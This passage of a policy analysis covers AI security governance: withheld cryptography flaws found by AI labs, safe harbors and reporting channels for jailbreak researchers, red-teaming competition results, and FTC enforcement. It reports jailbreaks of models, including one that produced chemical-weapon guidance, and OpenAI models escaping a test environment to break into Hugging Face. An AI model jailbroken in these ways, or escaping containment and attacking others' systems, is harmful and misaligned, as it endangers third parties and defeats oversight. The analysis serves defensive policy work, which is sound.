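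The order sets no criteria for choosing partners beyond the general aims of secure innovation and stronger infrastructure, so companies that already deal with AI developers and the White House are the most likely to be chosen. Officials could also favor companies that have supported them over ones that have annoyed them, and the administration's treatment of Anthropic in June gives some reason to worry about that. Publishing criteria would be an easy safeguard, and the government could still keep the names of sensitive partners secret.

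Section 2(c) of the White House order directs CISA to issue directives and guidance that make security tools easier to get for state and local authorities and for smaller operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Those tools can include covered frontier models "where appropriate". CISA's directives bind only federal civilian agencies, so CISA can offer a hospital help but can't require anyone to provide it. The order contains no new money, and the White House budget office is to look for existing grant programmes that could pay for work on AI vulnerability detection.

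A rural hospital may gain more if the makers of its patient record system and network equipment are trusted partners with access to a model than if it has access itself. The hospital runs software that other companies wrote, so it usually can't repair a flaw that the model finds, and it may have no staff who could interpret the results. This suggests choosing partners mainly by how many other organisations depend on their code, which would be a good reason to favour some large companies, and also some tiny open-source projects that are unlikely to be invited to the White House.

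Hospitals would still have problems of their own, such as old devices and badly configured networks. For these, CISA or a contractor could run the model on a hospital's behalf. But CISA would need both the model and the staff, and it is already short of people.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Ordinary disclosure depends on a vendor being able to write a patch. That was not the case in December 2026, because the weaknesses were in mathematics rather than in a particular program.

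On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models in recent months, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. They support a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of methods that use different mathematics and should resist quantum computers. Both now intend to switch in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than first planned. Their support for a faster move suggests that the weak algorithms are among the older ones that post-quantum standards replace.

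The public had first heard of the findings three days earlier, on 2 December, when three federal bodies, including the NSA, announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The three bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice that day the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets, and that the labs and the government then coordinated their statements to calm people down.

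The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to restrict further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause, but they restricted access to the findings and are strengthening safeguards so that their models don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

### How much to reveal

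The labs had more choices than full publication and silence:

| What the labs publish | What defenders can do | What attackers gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Nothing new | Nothing |
| That weaknesses exist | Speed up the switch, without knowing which systems are most exposed | A reason to search |
| Which algorithms are weak | Replace the most exposed systems first | A narrower search |
| The full method | Check the result and measure the danger | The attack itself |

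The labs and the government chose the second row. The case for keeping the method secret is currently strong. Replacing an algorithm means changing software and equipment worldwide, which takes years, so publishing the method today would give attackers that long to use it. Spies can also record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once they learn how, even if the algorithm has been replaced by then.

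But secrecy makes defenders' work harder. A hospital or bank with thousands of systems has to decide which to replace first without knowing which are weakest. Bitcoin owners, for example, authorise payments with signatures based on elliptic-curve mathematics, and The Rupture Brief notes that the joint statement leaves open whether this mathematics is affected. Outside cryptographers also can't check the labs' assurances. They can't judge how promptly the companies reported the weaknesses either, because the companies are withholding the exact dates of discovery.

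Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, argued against slowing the research (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She favours careful disclosure but thinks nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Cryptographers come to trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it, so a pause would mainly stop the people who would report what they found.

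The labs cited Goldwasser in their statement and have an obvious interest in continuing, but their own experience supports her argument. If two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, a third developer, possibly a foreign one, could well do the same.

In the 1970s, IBM researchers designing the US Data Encryption Standard discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened the cipher against it and, after talks with the NSA, kept the technique secret for more than 15 years, until academics published it around 1990. Very few people outside governments worked on cryptography in the 1970s. A company with a strong AI model can now put thousands of copies of it to work on the same problem, so a similar discovery would probably stay secret for much less time.

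This favours withholding the method for a limited period. In ordinary disclosure, the vendor knows when the researcher will publish, which pressures the vendor to act. The joint statement sets no date. The labs could commit to publishing once critical systems have switched, or after a fixed number of years, whichever comes first. Naming the affected algorithms sooner also looks reasonable, if independent cryptographers with access to the findings agree that the names would reveal little about the attack.

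Allies need information too, since their banks and armed forces use much of the same cryptography. The Record reported that the US had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but saw no immediate threat. This confirmation was useful because it came from experts outside the two companies and the US government. Each briefing raises the risk of a leak, but an ally that relies on vague public warnings may switch cryptography too slowly and expose the secrets the US shares with it. It would also be sensible to brief the Dutch and Japanese bodies that helped write the July disclosure guidance.

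### Flaws that a government wants to keep

An unfixed flaw endangers the American networks that the NSA protects, but it also helps the agency spy on foreign ones. An interagency review decides whether the US government discloses the flaws its agencies find or keeps them secret. The review has had a public charter since 2017, but outsiders can't see most of its decisions.

Keeping a software flaw secret can cause serious harm. The NSA's EternalBlue tool exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. It leaked in April 2017, and a month later criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

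A company might reasonably wonder whether the same could happen to flaws it submits to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, which the NSA helped set up. The Carnegie Mellon institute behind VINCE must stay independent and free of conflicts of interest, but its sponsor is the Department of War, the NSA's parent department. K&L Gates notes that such institutes must fully disclose their affairs to their sponsor, which may conflict with what submitters expect. Neither the June order nor the launch statement contains a promise that agencies won't use a submitted flaw before the vendor fixes it.

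In December the NSA urged an immediate switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is some evidence against the worst suspicion, because the agency can't use this method to enter networks that have switched. But American networks may switch faster than the NSA's foreign targets, and a secret method would then keep some of its value for spying. The reported request for a pause is consistent with wanting either to protect networks or to keep spying on them.

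The government could reassure companies with a rule that the clearinghouse must send every confirmed flaw it receives to the vendor within a few days, and that no agency may delay this or use the flaw in the meantime. The NSA would give up little, since it could still search for flaws itself, and companies would have less reason to withhold reports.

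## Working with independent security researchers

Clearinghouses and disclosure deadlines help only after somebody has found a flaw, and that person often works for neither the developer nor the government. The Hacktron researchers who broke into OpenAI were outsiders, as were the Amazon researchers who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Governments can make such research easier at little cost, mainly by reducing researchers' legal risk and making sure their reports reach the people who need them.

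### What outsiders add and what stops them

Independent researchers increase the number of people testing AI models. CAISI's 2026 budget would pay for about 43 experienced testers, while a single public competition in 2025 drew almost 2,000 people. Outsiders also keep testing after a model's release, in settings its developer didn't think to try. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists flaws that outsiders found in released models, including weaknesses in less widely used languages. Independent researchers also have less reason than a developer to play down a bad result, although some have a reason to exaggerate one because dramatic findings attract attention.

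Researchers can test most ordinary software on their own computers. But the leading AI models mostly run on their developers' machines, so researchers need an account and have to accept the terms of service. These terms usually forbid jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. Testing the safeguards therefore usually means breaking the terms, and the developer can respond by closing the researcher's account or threatening to sue.

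Account bans are the better documented of these two dangers. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, an image-generation company. They relied partly on informal discussions with colleagues and acknowledge that their sample leaves out everyone who was too worried to start. Much of the research they knew of used Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download and test without an account, or models from OpenAI, which was often lax in enforcing its rules. Researchers may therefore have avoided some models that needed scrutiny because they feared being banned.

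There is less evidence that lawsuits stop AI research. Companies have used computer-misuse law against security researchers, and OpenAI argued in its dispute with the New York Times that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking. Fear of a ban didn't stop everyone either. After Midjourney twice banned an artist who had shown that it reproduced copyrighted images, he opened two more accounts and finished the project.

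### The safe harbor proposal

A safe harbor is a promise or rule that protects good-faith security researchers from lawsuits and account bans. Longpre and colleagues asked developers to offer two kinds. Under a legal safe harbor, the developer agrees not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules, and declares that their access is "authorized" under computer-misuse law. Under a technical safe harbor, the developer makes reasonable efforts not to penalize their accounts, and restores any that it closes by mistake.

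In return, researchers must test only the systems that the rules cover, avoid harming users, stop if they come across other people's data, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The protection depends on researchers' conduct rather than their credentials, so an independent hobbyist could qualify.

In early 2024 several developers already had safe harbors, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as break-ins to other users' accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. This made their safe harbors much less useful, because a developer embarrassed by a finding could decide that the researcher had acted in bad faith. The proposal would let researchers justify their conduct in court instead.

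The legal promise is stronger than most pledges. A developer that has publicly authorised a kind of testing will struggle to persuade a judge that the tester had no authorisation. But the promise covers only that developer's own civil claims. It can't prevent a criminal prosecution, and generating some kinds of content is a crime whatever the purpose.

### What US law protects

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it illegal to access a computer without authorisation and allows victims to sue. In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under this law. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety.

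The policy protects someone who finds that an AI agent leaks passwords. It less clearly protects someone who finds that a chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent, because that may not count as a security flaw. HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. The department had not done so by January 2026, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The policy also leaves companies free to sue, and a future administration could withdraw it.

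Copyright law is a second concern because Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans people from breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions, and in the 2024 round researchers asked for one that would cover tests of AI systems' trustworthiness. The Justice Department and NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, supported protection for this research.

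The U.S. Copyright Office refused the exemption in October 2024, for a reason that partly helped the researchers. In *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the official in charge concluded that the methods they had described mostly don't break a digital lock. Someone who opens a new account after a ban still logs in with a valid password, and a model processes a cleverly worded request in the same way as any other. The researchers' problem was that companies control access to their systems, which a copyright exemption wouldn't change. The office quoted Longpre and colleagues' warning that legal protection doesn't prevent account suspensions.

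The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* argues that researchers can now cite this reasoning if a company threatens them under section 1201. But the reasoning isn't an exemption, and a court could disagree with it. Researchers who break encryption to study something other than security may still violate the law. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), a Copyright Office official stressed that the decision was about the scope of section 1201, not whether the research was a good idea.

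Petitions for new exemptions in the next round were due in August 2026, and supporters have until 7 December to submit evidence, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. Even a generous exemption would not protect researchers from account bans or liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A clearer Justice Department policy would help more, and the department could issue one without Congress. But only Congress could give researchers lasting protection from civil suits by companies that refuse to promise not to sue.

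### Where to report a flaw that affects several companies

A researcher who finds a jailbreak and is protected from lawsuits still has to decide whom to tell. Jailbreaks often transfer between models, so a method that works on one company's product may also work on several others. The researcher might have to find the right inbox and fill in a different form for each company. Many report the jailbreak to only one developer, post it on social media, or give up.

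*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper by more than 30 researchers, including Longpre, makes three recommendations, which Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) summarises. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow common rules of conduct. Companies would offer legal and technical safe harbors. A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to every affected developer and keep a public record of how they responded.

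*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, July 2026) introduced FLARE-AI, a demonstration website that prepares one report for many recipients. Users have to fill in only six fields, with up to 30 available for more detail. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and staff at Anthropic and Google were among those who advised on the design. So far the site delivers reports to only a few organisations, and users have to send the rest themselves. It will save researchers a lot of time if the large developers agree to receive its reports, but very little otherwise.

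### What companies have adopted

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the 2024 proposal by extending its safe harbor to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though it remained somewhat unclear which activities this covered. In January 2026 HackerOne launched a standard safe harbor for AI research that any company can adopt. Adopters promise not to take legal action against researchers, and to support them if someone else pursues them over authorised work. OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control through their own programmes.

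Reporting channels have improved less. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, compared what the developers accepted as of August. Both test AI safeguards, so they have an interest in better terms for testers, but they cite specific programme rules.

| Developer | Jailbreak reports it accepts | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Weapons-related, through a bounty programme | Approved applicants only; a nondisclosure agreement covers all findings |
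| Anthropic | Weapons-related, through a bounty programme | Approved applicants only; no disclosure without the company's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic | Hacking-related, for Fable 5 | Open to anyone; no payment; researchers may publish after agreeing the timing, and may tell other developers |
| Google | None through its disclosure programme | Users can send feedback inside the product |
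| Meta | None through its disclosure programme | |
| xAI | None through its bounty programme | Researchers can write to an email address |

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used xAI's address to report a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Anthropic's two programmes differ in openness, although weapons-related jailbreaks are at least as dangerous as hacking-related ones. The company opened the hacking channel after the government had forced it to withdraw Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. That explanation is reasonable, but secrecy is also easier to justify for weapons, because a leaked answer could remain dangerous for decades.

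### Developers' objections

Developers worry that attackers will pose as researchers. This isn't much of a problem for legal protections, because a court can later examine what someone did. An attacker who stole data would have broken the rules and lost the protection.

The worry is more serious for account bans, because a developer has to decide within minutes whether to cut off a suspicious user, and a researcher's requests may look exactly like an attacker's. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for their conduct. Researchers without a sponsor could appeal after a ban. Vetting costs money, and it favours people with connections, which was one of the original complaints about company programmes. Having a person read each appeal within a week would be cheaper and help more people.

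Google has a different objection, that disclosure programmes suit jailbreaks poorly because a fix "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried Google's feedback buttons, which gave them no way to describe a method and no confirmation that anyone had received the report. Google is probably right that fixing jailbreaks one at a time won't make a model secure, but a developer planning a long-term repair still needs to know which methods work. Its objection is therefore a better argument against a fixed repair deadline than against a proper channel for receiving reports.

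Nondisclosure agreements are justified until a fix is ready, since publishing a flaw earlier would help attackers, but this doesn't justify a permanent ban on discussing flaws the company has already repaired. Developers may also want secrecy to protect themselves, because a record of reported flaws could help someone who later sues them for negligence. A law could prevent a report from being used against a company that acted on it promptly. Without that condition, the law would reward companies that ignore reports.

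### A dangerous capability that nobody can patch

The safe harbor proposal assumes the developer can fix the flaw. But if a researcher finds that an open-weight model gives useful help with making a biological weapon after cheap extra training, and thousands of people have already downloaded it, the developer can't add a filter to those copies or recall them.

A legal safe harbor would still let the researcher report the finding without fear that the developer would sue. A technical safe harbor would be irrelevant, because nobody needs an account to run the model. After 90 days, the researcher will have met the usual conditions and may publish the details unless a law forbids it. But no deadline can make the developer produce a patch here, and publication would mainly teach people how to misuse the model.

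Permanent silence would also be dangerous. Companies that make DNA to order could screen purchases more carefully if they knew about the risk, and officials could reconsider how they treat the developer's next release. A nondisclosure agreement that requires the developer's consent for any disclosure could keep both groups uninformed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an exception for reports to governments, which this case strongly supports.

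The 90-day rule could let researchers disclose that the problem exists and how severe it is, but not the method. Someone other than the developer would have to decide whether a flaw has no fix, since a developer could otherwise claim that a flaw can't be fixed to keep an embarrassing report from being published. CAISSI is the obvious candidate in the United States because its mandate covers biological and chemical risks. But the White House has stopped it from publishing most of its work, and it can't compel anyone to act, so a researcher might reasonably want to inform an independent coordinator as well.

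Most leading models run only on their developers' servers, which makes a dangerous capability easier to contain. The developer can limit the capability to vetted users or withdraw the model. Either is expensive, so a researcher who reports such a capability should expect the developer to dispute how serious it is.

### Public testing events

Organisers of a public testing event avoid many of these problems by giving everyone permission in advance. One such event, supported by the Biden White House, took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. About 2,200 people tried to make eight language models misbehave, each in a short session at a terminal. The tasks ranged well beyond security, and the models were chatbots that couldn't take actions of their own.

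A much larger competition in March and April 2025 tested AI agents. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it with funding from the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. Participants attacked 22 models in 44 simulated situations, such as an assistant handling medical records, without being told which model was which. Automated systems judged most of the results, and British government experts handled appeals. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, was a co-judge.

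Participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI models to break rules, and about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 1.47% against one version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 6.49% against Meta's Llama 3.3, according to Gray Swan (2025). Participants got every model to break every type of rule they tested.

Even the lowest rate is poor protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1.47% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 77% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9853^100). Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from failures and some tasks are harder than others, so this figure is only illustrative.

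*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the academic paper on the competition, found that larger and more capable models weren't consistently more secure, and that attacks that worked on the most robust models tended to work on weaker ones too. The second finding supports shared reporting, because a flaw that one careful developer learns about probably also affects its less careful competitors.

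The same pattern appeared in a later competition, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempted attacks against 13 models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports at least one successful attack on each model. CAISI helped design the analysis and will receive data on the attacks, which it can use to improve its own tests.

These events are cheap. The 2025 prize fund was $171,800, about half of what IFP estimates one experienced government evaluator costs in a year, though this leaves out the cost of running the competition. But the participants attacked simulated systems under the organisers' rules. Seven of the 22 models also remain anonymous at their developers' request, so customers choosing between products learned less than the developers did. The models are now long out of date, so the 2025 percentages are a poor guide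 to how secure current models are.

### Asking experts for advice

The government can also ask outsiders for advice without having them attack any systems. In February 2024 NIST launched a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and nonprofits to advise on AI safety. Its members contribute to work that NIST publishes under its own name, so it is hard to tell what their advice changed. Longpre and colleagues suggested that the consortium could promote safe harbors among its members, but the standard version companies can now adopt came from HackerOne, a private business.

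CAISI's request for information on agent security is better documented. In January 2026 the centre asked developers, users and security researchers how attackers threaten AI agents, how to measure the danger, and how to limit and monitor agents' access. Comments closed on 9 March. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, counted more than 80 substantive replies.

Ten weeks after the deadline, NIST published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Most respondents agreed that AI agents create new threats, that these threats discourage organisations from using agents, and that established security practices still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

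That was quick for a public consultation, but it produced a summary of opinions. NIST (2026) had said only that the replies would inform future voluntary guidelines and the centre's own research. Two months after the summary appeared, OpenAI's models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The January request had asked about this kind of containment. We can't know whether faster guidance would have prevented the break-in, since OpenAI could have ignored it. But a request for information is only a first step towards engagement, and CAISSI would still have to give the same experts a draft to test.

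## Security promises made to consumers

Customers and consumer protection agencies can sometimes hold an AI developer to a security promise if the developer made it to its customers. Testers and independent researchers can show that a system is insecure, but they can't hold the developer to a promise. A promise to customers can be a public claim, a contract term or a standard product label. Who can enforce it depends on which form it takes, and differs from who can enforce a pledge to government.

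| Form | Invented example | Who can act on a breach | Usual result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pledge to government | A signed promise to guard models | Nobody | Bad publicity |
| Public claim | A web page stating that outside experts test every model | The FTC and state attorneys general; in many states, customers too | An order to drop the claim and fix the practice |
| Contract term | A clause promising to report break-ins within 72 hours | The customer who agreed to it | Compensation, often up to a low limit |
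| Product label | A security mark on an app's download page | Whoever runs the labelling scheme | Loss of the mark |

Contracts usually give ordinary consumers weak protection because the developer writes the terms, although a customer can enforce a contract without waiting for an official to act. OpenAI's terms of December 2024, for example, offered its services "as is" and sent most disputes to private arbitration. They limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Someone paying $20 a month for ChatGPT could therefore recover at most $240, which might cover an hour of a lawyer's time. Consumers depend much more on the FTC than on their contracts.

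### When a security claim is deceptive

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive practices. The FTC (1983) explained how it interprets the ban in a letter to Congress. It looks for three things:

- **A claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead.** The agency doesn't have to prove that anyone was actually misled.
- **A reasonable consumer.** The agency asks how a sensible member of the intended audience would understand the claim. If the claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one.
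- **Materiality.** The claim must be likely to affect what consumers buy or do. The agency presumes this for anything a company states expressly, and for most claims about safety.

Suppose a developer advertises that it "takes security seriously and protects its models with industry-leading safeguards". Thieves then copy its model weights, and an investigation finds that staff needed only a password to access them. "Takes security seriously" is close to puffery, a boast that consumers discount and the FTC generally leaves alone. "Industry-leading" sounds more like a factual claim, but rivals don't publish their defences, so it is hard to show that any of them had better ones. The FTC would have to argue that a reasonable customer took the whole advertisement as a promise of decent security, and might need a survey to prove it.

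If the same developer, with the same poor security, had advertised that "nobody can reach our model weights without a physical security key", the claim would be unambiguous and false. It would be presumed material, although the company could try to show that its customers don't care how it guards weights. An investigator would need little more than the access records to make the case.

So the careless developer is safer if it is vague with customers, and so is a fairly careful one. If a specific promise would bring in $2 million of extra business but add a 10% chance of a case costing $30 million, the company loses $1 million on average by making it. Saying nothing is safer still, because an omission is deceptive only if the missing information is needed to stop something else from misleading people. The FTC noted in 1983 that not every omission is deceptive, even where disclosure would benefit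 consumers.

Vague wording protects a company only to a point. The FTC judges the overall impression of an advertisement, and it expects companies to have evidence for factual claims before they make them. It is more reluctant to bring cases over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge for themselves, because their sellers have little to gain from lying. Consumers can't judge an AI developer's security that way, so this reason for restraint doesn't apply. Section 5 also bans unfair practices, even if the company has made no claim. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

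### Cases about broken security promises

The case that established the FTC's role in computer security involved both parts of section 5. Hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and took the payment card details of more than 600,000 people. Wyndham's privacy policy had promised standard protections such as firewalls and encryption, but the FTC alleged that the company had stored card details in readable text. Wyndham argued that the agency had no authority over cybersecurity. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2015 when it ruled on the unfairness claim. Wyndham settled that December, agreeing to 20 years of security duties but paying no fine.

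The FTC's 2020 case against Zoom depended on a more precise promise. The company had advertised end-to-end encryption, which means only the people on a call can decode it. According to the FTC, Zoom kept keys that could have let it decode its customers' meetings. The technical term made the case easy, as the security key does in the invented example.

The FTC has treated even vague marketing as a security promise. GoDaddy, which hosts websites for millions of customers, many of them small businesses, claimed to provide "award-winning security" (Dissent, 2025, *FTC Finalizes Order with GoDaddy over Data Security Failures*). Intruders repeatedly got into customers' websites between 2019 and December 2022. The FTC's *GoDaddy Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2025) lists what the agency thought was missing, including multi-factor authentication, proper management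 of software updates and monitoring for threats. The FTC read GoDaddy's marketing as a claim that its security was reasonable, and called that claim deceptive. It brought a separate count for unfairness.

This worked because GoDaddy lacked such basic protections. A frontier developer probably has all of them and still can't keep out a foreign intelligence service. If it advertised "strong security", the FTC would struggle to call that false, because no company in the industry does much better. Section 5 therefore works much better for punishing negligence than for pushing developers towards the higher levels on RAND's scale.

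For 20 years, the order against GoDaddy requires an independent assessor to examine the company's security every two years, senior executives to certify compliance each year, and the company to report further data incidents to the FTC. ThaiCERT's *The FTC Accuses GoDaddy of Cybersecurity Failures Spanning Several Years* puts the fine for breaking the order at up to $51,744 per violation. The September accord also provides for outside auditors, but not for reports to the government.

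But GoDaddy paid no fine for the original failures, because the FTC generally can't impose one for a first deceptive claim under section 5. The agency brought its complaint in January 2025, more than two years after the last breach, and finalised the order that May. An AI developer would have replaced its models several times in that period. The GoDaddy breaches also all came after the Wyndham ruling, so the threat of an order didn't prevent them.

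Courts also limit what the FTC can demand. In 2018 an appeals court threw out its order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because the order required a "reasonable" security programme without specifying what that meant. The agency seems to have learned from this, since its GoDaddy order includes measures tailored to the company's failures. It would need considerable expertise to write similarly specific requirements for a company that guards model weights.

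### The FTC's AI cases and its present stance

The agency's recent AI cases mostly concern exaggerated claims about what a product can do:

- **DoNotPay** advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed like one.
- **IntelliVision** claimed that its facial recognition software had no racial or gender bias.
- **Evolv Technologies** told schools and other customers that its AI scanners would detect weapons while ignoring harmless objects. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts.
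- **Workado** claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. An independent test put the figure at 53% for general text.

Sayyed (2026), in comments on FTC policy published by the think tank TechFreedom, cites all four as ordinary applications of deception law to AI. They support the point about vagueness, since a figure like 98% can be tested. None concerns the security of an AI system itself.

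Until this autumn, the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, seemed unlikely to bring such a case. As a commissioner in 2024, he opposed a settlement with Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews, because he thought the agency was punishing a developer for what others might do with its product. The agency had cancelled that order by the end of 2025. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan describes how Ferguson's position changed after the Hugging Face break-in. On 25 September 2026, he argued that existing law covers AI agents and that a company can't escape liability by blaming its tool. Ferguson doesn't want new laws until the existing ones have proved insufficient.

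Five days later the agency confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The confirmation came the day after the companies signed the September accord, although the New York Post reported that the investigation had been under way for months. On 14 October the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, as first reported in Curi's Axios article *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Axios story, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The agency also plans to make executives testify.

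The request for marketing materials suggests the FTC wants to compare the companies' claims with what happened. That could be productive, because investigators can obtain internal records that journalists and customers never see. An investigation can end without a case, and the agency has not accused either company of breaking the law.

Consumer law has one advantage over hacking law, which is that deception requires no intent. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who access a computer intentionally, and Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that it extends poorly to agents acting on their own. The harder problem for the FTC is that Hugging Face was harmed as the target of a test, and no advertisement had misled it.

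An implied claim might help. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which AI companies could be deceiving users if they steer a model's answers towards undisclosed ideological goals. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* explains that the proposal rests partly on what users reasonably expect from an AI system, and so goes beyond earlier cases about claimed abilities. If selling a chatbot implies that its answers aim to be accurate, selling an agent could imply that it won't break into other people's computers. I think the second implication is at least as natural as the first. But it would protect people who buy the agent, and would hardly apply to a research model that nobody has bought.

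Zweifel-Keegan also argues that the FTC can enforce the September accord. The GoDaddy case offers some support. In one count, the FTC alleged that the company had falsely claimed to follow Privacy Shield, a framework for moving personal data from Europe to the United States. Joining was voluntary, but once a company told the public that it followed the framework's rules, the FTC could treat breaking them as deception. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak dissented from that count.

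Under the same reasoning, a developer that tells customers it complies with the accord, but has hired no auditor, would be making a false claim. The FTC would have a harder case against a developer that signed the accord but never mentioned it to customers. It could argue that a public signing at the White House is itself a claim, but it would still have to show that the claim was likely to affect what people buy. The accord's vague wording would be another obstacle, as it was with the 2023 commitments. Some state laws avoid part of this problem by directly banning false safety statements by frontier developers.

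### Security labels on connected devices

A label replaces each company's own wording with a standard statement that somebody else has defined. A buyer can then compare two products without reading either company's security documents, and a company can't make its promise vaguer than its competitor's. Governments have tried labels most seriously with connected devices such as cameras, routers and baby monitors.

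The US version is the Cyber Trust Mark, a shield-shaped logo for wireless household devices. *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024), a Federal Communications Commission rule, created the label as a voluntary scheme. A QR code beside the logo leads to a public registry that lists details such as how long the manufacturer promises security updates. The White House (2025) announced the launch in January 2025, when 11 companies had been conditionally approved to administer the label, with UL Solutions, a testing company, as lead administrator.

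No product carrying the Cyber Trust Mark has reached shoppers yet. The FCC paused the scheme in June 2025 over UL Solutions' links to China, and the company withdrew in December, according to Neenan (2026). In April the FCC chose the ioXt Alliance as the replacement (FCC, 2026). In October the commissioner in charge said she hoped labelled products would be on sale within a year (DiMolfetta, 2026).

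Basic details of the Cyber Trust Mark are still under discussion. Geller (2026), in *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program*, lists the label's design, complaints, checks on products already on sale and what happens to products that fall out of compliance. A committee of stakeholders wanted manufacturers to renew their certification every five years. The FCC's security bureau prefers every three years, because a five-year-old certificate could leave buyers with outdated protection. Comments close on 23 December, according to the Nextgov story *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026).

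Singapore's Cyber Security Agency launched a security labelling scheme with four levels in October 2020. At the lower two, manufacturers declare that they meet requirements such as unique default passwords and regular updates. At the upper two, independent laboratories test the product, and at the highest level they try to break into it. Small manufacturers can therefore join at low cost, and buyers can see which products a laboratory has tested. Singapore soon made the lowest level compulsory for home Wi-Fi routers. Finland, Germany and South Korea have agreed to recognise its labels.

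Britain began with a voluntary code of practice in October 2018. The first of its 13 guidelines was a ban on default passwords that are the same on every device. Few manufacturers acted on the code. The second guideline was to give researchers a way to report flaws. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, found that about 10% of connected-device makers worldwide did this in 2018 and about 27% in 2022, although it was one of the cheapest guidelines to follow.

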